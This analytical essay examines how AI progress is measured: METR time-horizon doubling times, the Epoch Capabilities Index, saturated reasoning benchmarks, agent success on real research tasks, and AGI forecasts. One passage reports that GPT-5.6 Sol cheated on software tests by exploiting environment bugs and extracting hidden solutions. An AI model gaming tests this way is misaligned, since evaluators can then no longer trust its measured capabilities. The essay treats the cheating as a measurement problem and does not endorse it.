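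The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. In January, METR estimated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months in June, and the November update gives 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

Some of the spread reflects a real speed-up, since growth was slower before 2024 on every version of the data. The choice of tasks also accounts for some of it. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on the fewest models.

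In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) argues that the jump to Opus 4.6, which doubled the previous record in two months, could be a statistical artefact. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The resulting interval, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was extremely noisy.

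The task set behind these figures had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, METR had posted a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR didn't consider either number a reliable measure of what the model could do. The 11.3-hour figure may well be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

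### Turning doublings into levels

The time horizon is measured in units of time, so it can give a distance between levels, which most level scales lack. Suppose four levels begin at tasks of 1, 8, 40 and 167 hours, or roughly an hour, a day, a week and a month of work. The number of doublings between two thresholds is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. From an hour to a day is 3 doublings, from a day to a week is 2.3, and from a week to a month is 2.1. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time it takes to get from one level to the next.

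| Doubling time | Hour to day | Day to week | Week to month | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 19.3 months | 15.0 months | 13.3 months | 48 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 12.9 months | 10.0 months | 8.9 months | 32 months |
| 4 months (Anthropic, June 2026) | 12.0 months | 9.3 months | 8.2 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10.8 months | 8.4 months | 7.4 months | 27 months |
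| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.8 months | 6.8 months | 6.0 months | 22 months |

In every row, the waits between levels get shorter even though the pace within the row is constant, because the later thresholds are fewer doublings apart. Anyone who saw only the dates on which models reached each level would think progress was speeding up.

The recorded dates fit the faster rows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at one hour in February 2025, Opus 4.6 was past eight hours twelve months later, and Astra reached about forty hours seven months after that, in September 2026. Each date is for the first model measured above a threshold, so models may have crossed it earlier. Astra was also measured on a different set of tasks from Opus 4.6.

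If Astra was at forty hours in September 2026, models would reach a month of work in March 2027 at the 89-day rate, in April at METR's November rate, and in October at the rate since 2019. These dates assume that the trend holds. In its original paper, METR tested straight-line and faster-than-exponential curves on models up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. That evidence can't rule out a slowdown, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential. METR also points out that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve flattens.

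Uncertainty in each measurement also makes a model's level uncertain. Opus 4.6's interval covers the hour, day and week levels. GPT-5.6 Sol is at the day level or beyond the month level, depending on how its cheating is counted. If a level required 80% success, Opus 4.5 wouldn't have reached the first one, because its 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so under a stricter standard, models would mostly just reach each level later. At four months per doubling, the delay for a model like Opus 4.5 would be about fourteen months.

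### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, most of which other people built. The scores can't simply be averaged, because few models have been tested on all the benchmarks and 60% on a hard test may be better than 95% on an easy one.

Epoch AI's solution is similar to the way exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. Its statistical model gives each AI one number for capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

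score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then looks for the values of capability, difficulty and slope that best reproduce all the scores. The method can still compare two models that never took the same benchmark if other models took both, because the other models' scores show which benchmark was harder. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, harder benchmarks are needed to tell them apart.

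Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The rate has hardly changed since the paper. Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year in September 2026, and the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took thirteen months, or about 16 points a year.

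A steady rise on this index is compatible with a time horizon that keeps doubling. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 5.9 times while the index gained 24 points, or about 4 points per doubling. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the index gained about 5 points per doubling. The linear rise in the index and the exponential rise in the time horizon are therefore probably much the same trend rather than two separate findings.

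METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's steady trend, because METR also counted unreleased models. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a doubling matters to Anthropic because the company has set a trigger for stronger security and monitoring at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. An index of public models would show such a speedup late.

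The index's points are not levels, because a system doesn't have to meet any particular condition to score 150 and gains no particular ability at 151. If the statistical model is right, the index is what Stevens's classification calls an interval scale, like Celsius. Ten points mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. Astra's score of 167 is a third higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but that doesn't mean Astra is a third more capable. Someone could define levels on the index by finding out what systems at 150, 160 and 170 can reliably do, though a single score would still hide how unevenly a system performs across tasks.

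### Reasoning tests that filled up

Individual benchmarks show the pace more vividly, because their designers choose problems that current models can't do. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games with no instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

| Test | Score at or near launch | Later score | Time between them |
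|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 10% | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | About 5% | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Less than 6 months |

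Other models have matched the ARC-AGI-1 result, and OpenAI reports 98.5% for Astra. OpenAI's launch page for Astra rounds its FrontierMath score up to 98%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared Tier 4 saturated. The final score is based on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have lowered some earlier scores and made progress look faster than it was.

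The easier FrontierMath problems show that the rise wasn't sudden. The best score on the benchmark rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025, Transformer reported at the time.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same day but from different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, so if Astra has worked out that red tiles are dangerous, it may have to work that out again on the next turn. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", lets Astra keep its reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

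The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, and Live Science reports that rival developers can't use it. The 62.7% is therefore the fair figure for comparing models, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do in a well-designed product. The harness added 37 points, more than the 32.5 points separating Astra in the standard harness from Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. A chart that mixed results from the two harnesses would show a leap in September about twice as large as one that used only the standard harness.

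Even like-for-like percentages can mislead about speed, because scores usually follow an S-shape, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose by about 7 points a month from March to July and by about 24 points a month from July to September. But measured in the logarithm of the odds, as in Epoch AI's formula, the monthly gain was 1.1 in the first period and 1.0 in the second, so Astra improved on Opus 5 at about the rate expected from the earlier trend.

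As models reach the top scores on tests more quickly, developers are looking for measures that have no maximum score. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. A base model is a language model before its developers train it to follow instructions, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity can keep falling by small amounts for years, but it doesn't measure what later training and a good harness add, and those additions seem to account for much of what has changed since o1.

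### Slower progress on messier work

METR rejects the inference that its chart shows AI will soon replace much of the workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people post it with that message. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of running a test.

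METR's November update was partly an attempt to measure judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, but none of the designs was good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

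One reason for the gap is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and so works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can check within a day whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Another METR experiment compared models' research ability with the cost of human effort. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% costs about $2,500 of human effort. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate,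 $10,000 of human effort would have gained about 4%. That estimate is very uncertain, and METR didn't test the models of autumn 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents complete without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

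These results are far below METR's. Astra has a 50% horizon of about forty hours on METR's tasks, yet OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the real tasks that take its researchers two to four hours. Part of the difference is that these researchers know their own systems, so a job that takes one of them three hours might take a METR contractor a day or more.

Whether models are also improving more slowly at real work depends on the success rate. One can draw a logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, taking the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

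| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents are improving only a little more slowly on real research than on METR's tasks when measured at a 50% success rate, but they have barely improved at an 80% success rate. They got much better at long tasks they used to fail almost every time, but they still fail too many short tasks to make much progress at the 80% level.

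The 50% row is more reliable than the 80% row. The 80% row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either range, where small errors greatly affect the result. If the March figure for the longer tasks had been 10% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been 16 minutes instead of 27.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, reaches a similar conclusion from more of the companies' data. It argues that 80% horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts suggest and grew much more slowly from June to October. According to Faisal, Naam puts them at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam is right that those charts are a poor guide to how much unsupervised work a firm can hand over today. His title goes too far, because METR never claimed to measure that,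 and the 50% figures from the same company show rapid improvement on real work.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who expect fast progress mostly extend the trends on checkable tasks. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks, which agrees with the conversion above. Its co-founder Jack Clark went further in May 2026, putting the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's Anthropic study puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says bottlenecks could appear.

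Slower forecasts often concern a harder target. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of past predictions, expected it in 2047. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

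In July 2026, a group of users on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker system must pass a conversation test and some exams, and play an old video game. The stronger one must also be able to assemble a model car, so its date depends on progress in robotics as well as in language models.

Some of the disagreement is about the pace of progress rather than definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If he is right, the month-long level will come later than every date in the conversion. In the other direction, Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

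Forecasts also depend heavily on which success rate is extrapolated. If the trends in OpenAI's research tasks continued unchanged, its agents would complete half of all week-long tasks by about July 2028, but they wouldn't complete 80% of day-long tasks until about 2034.
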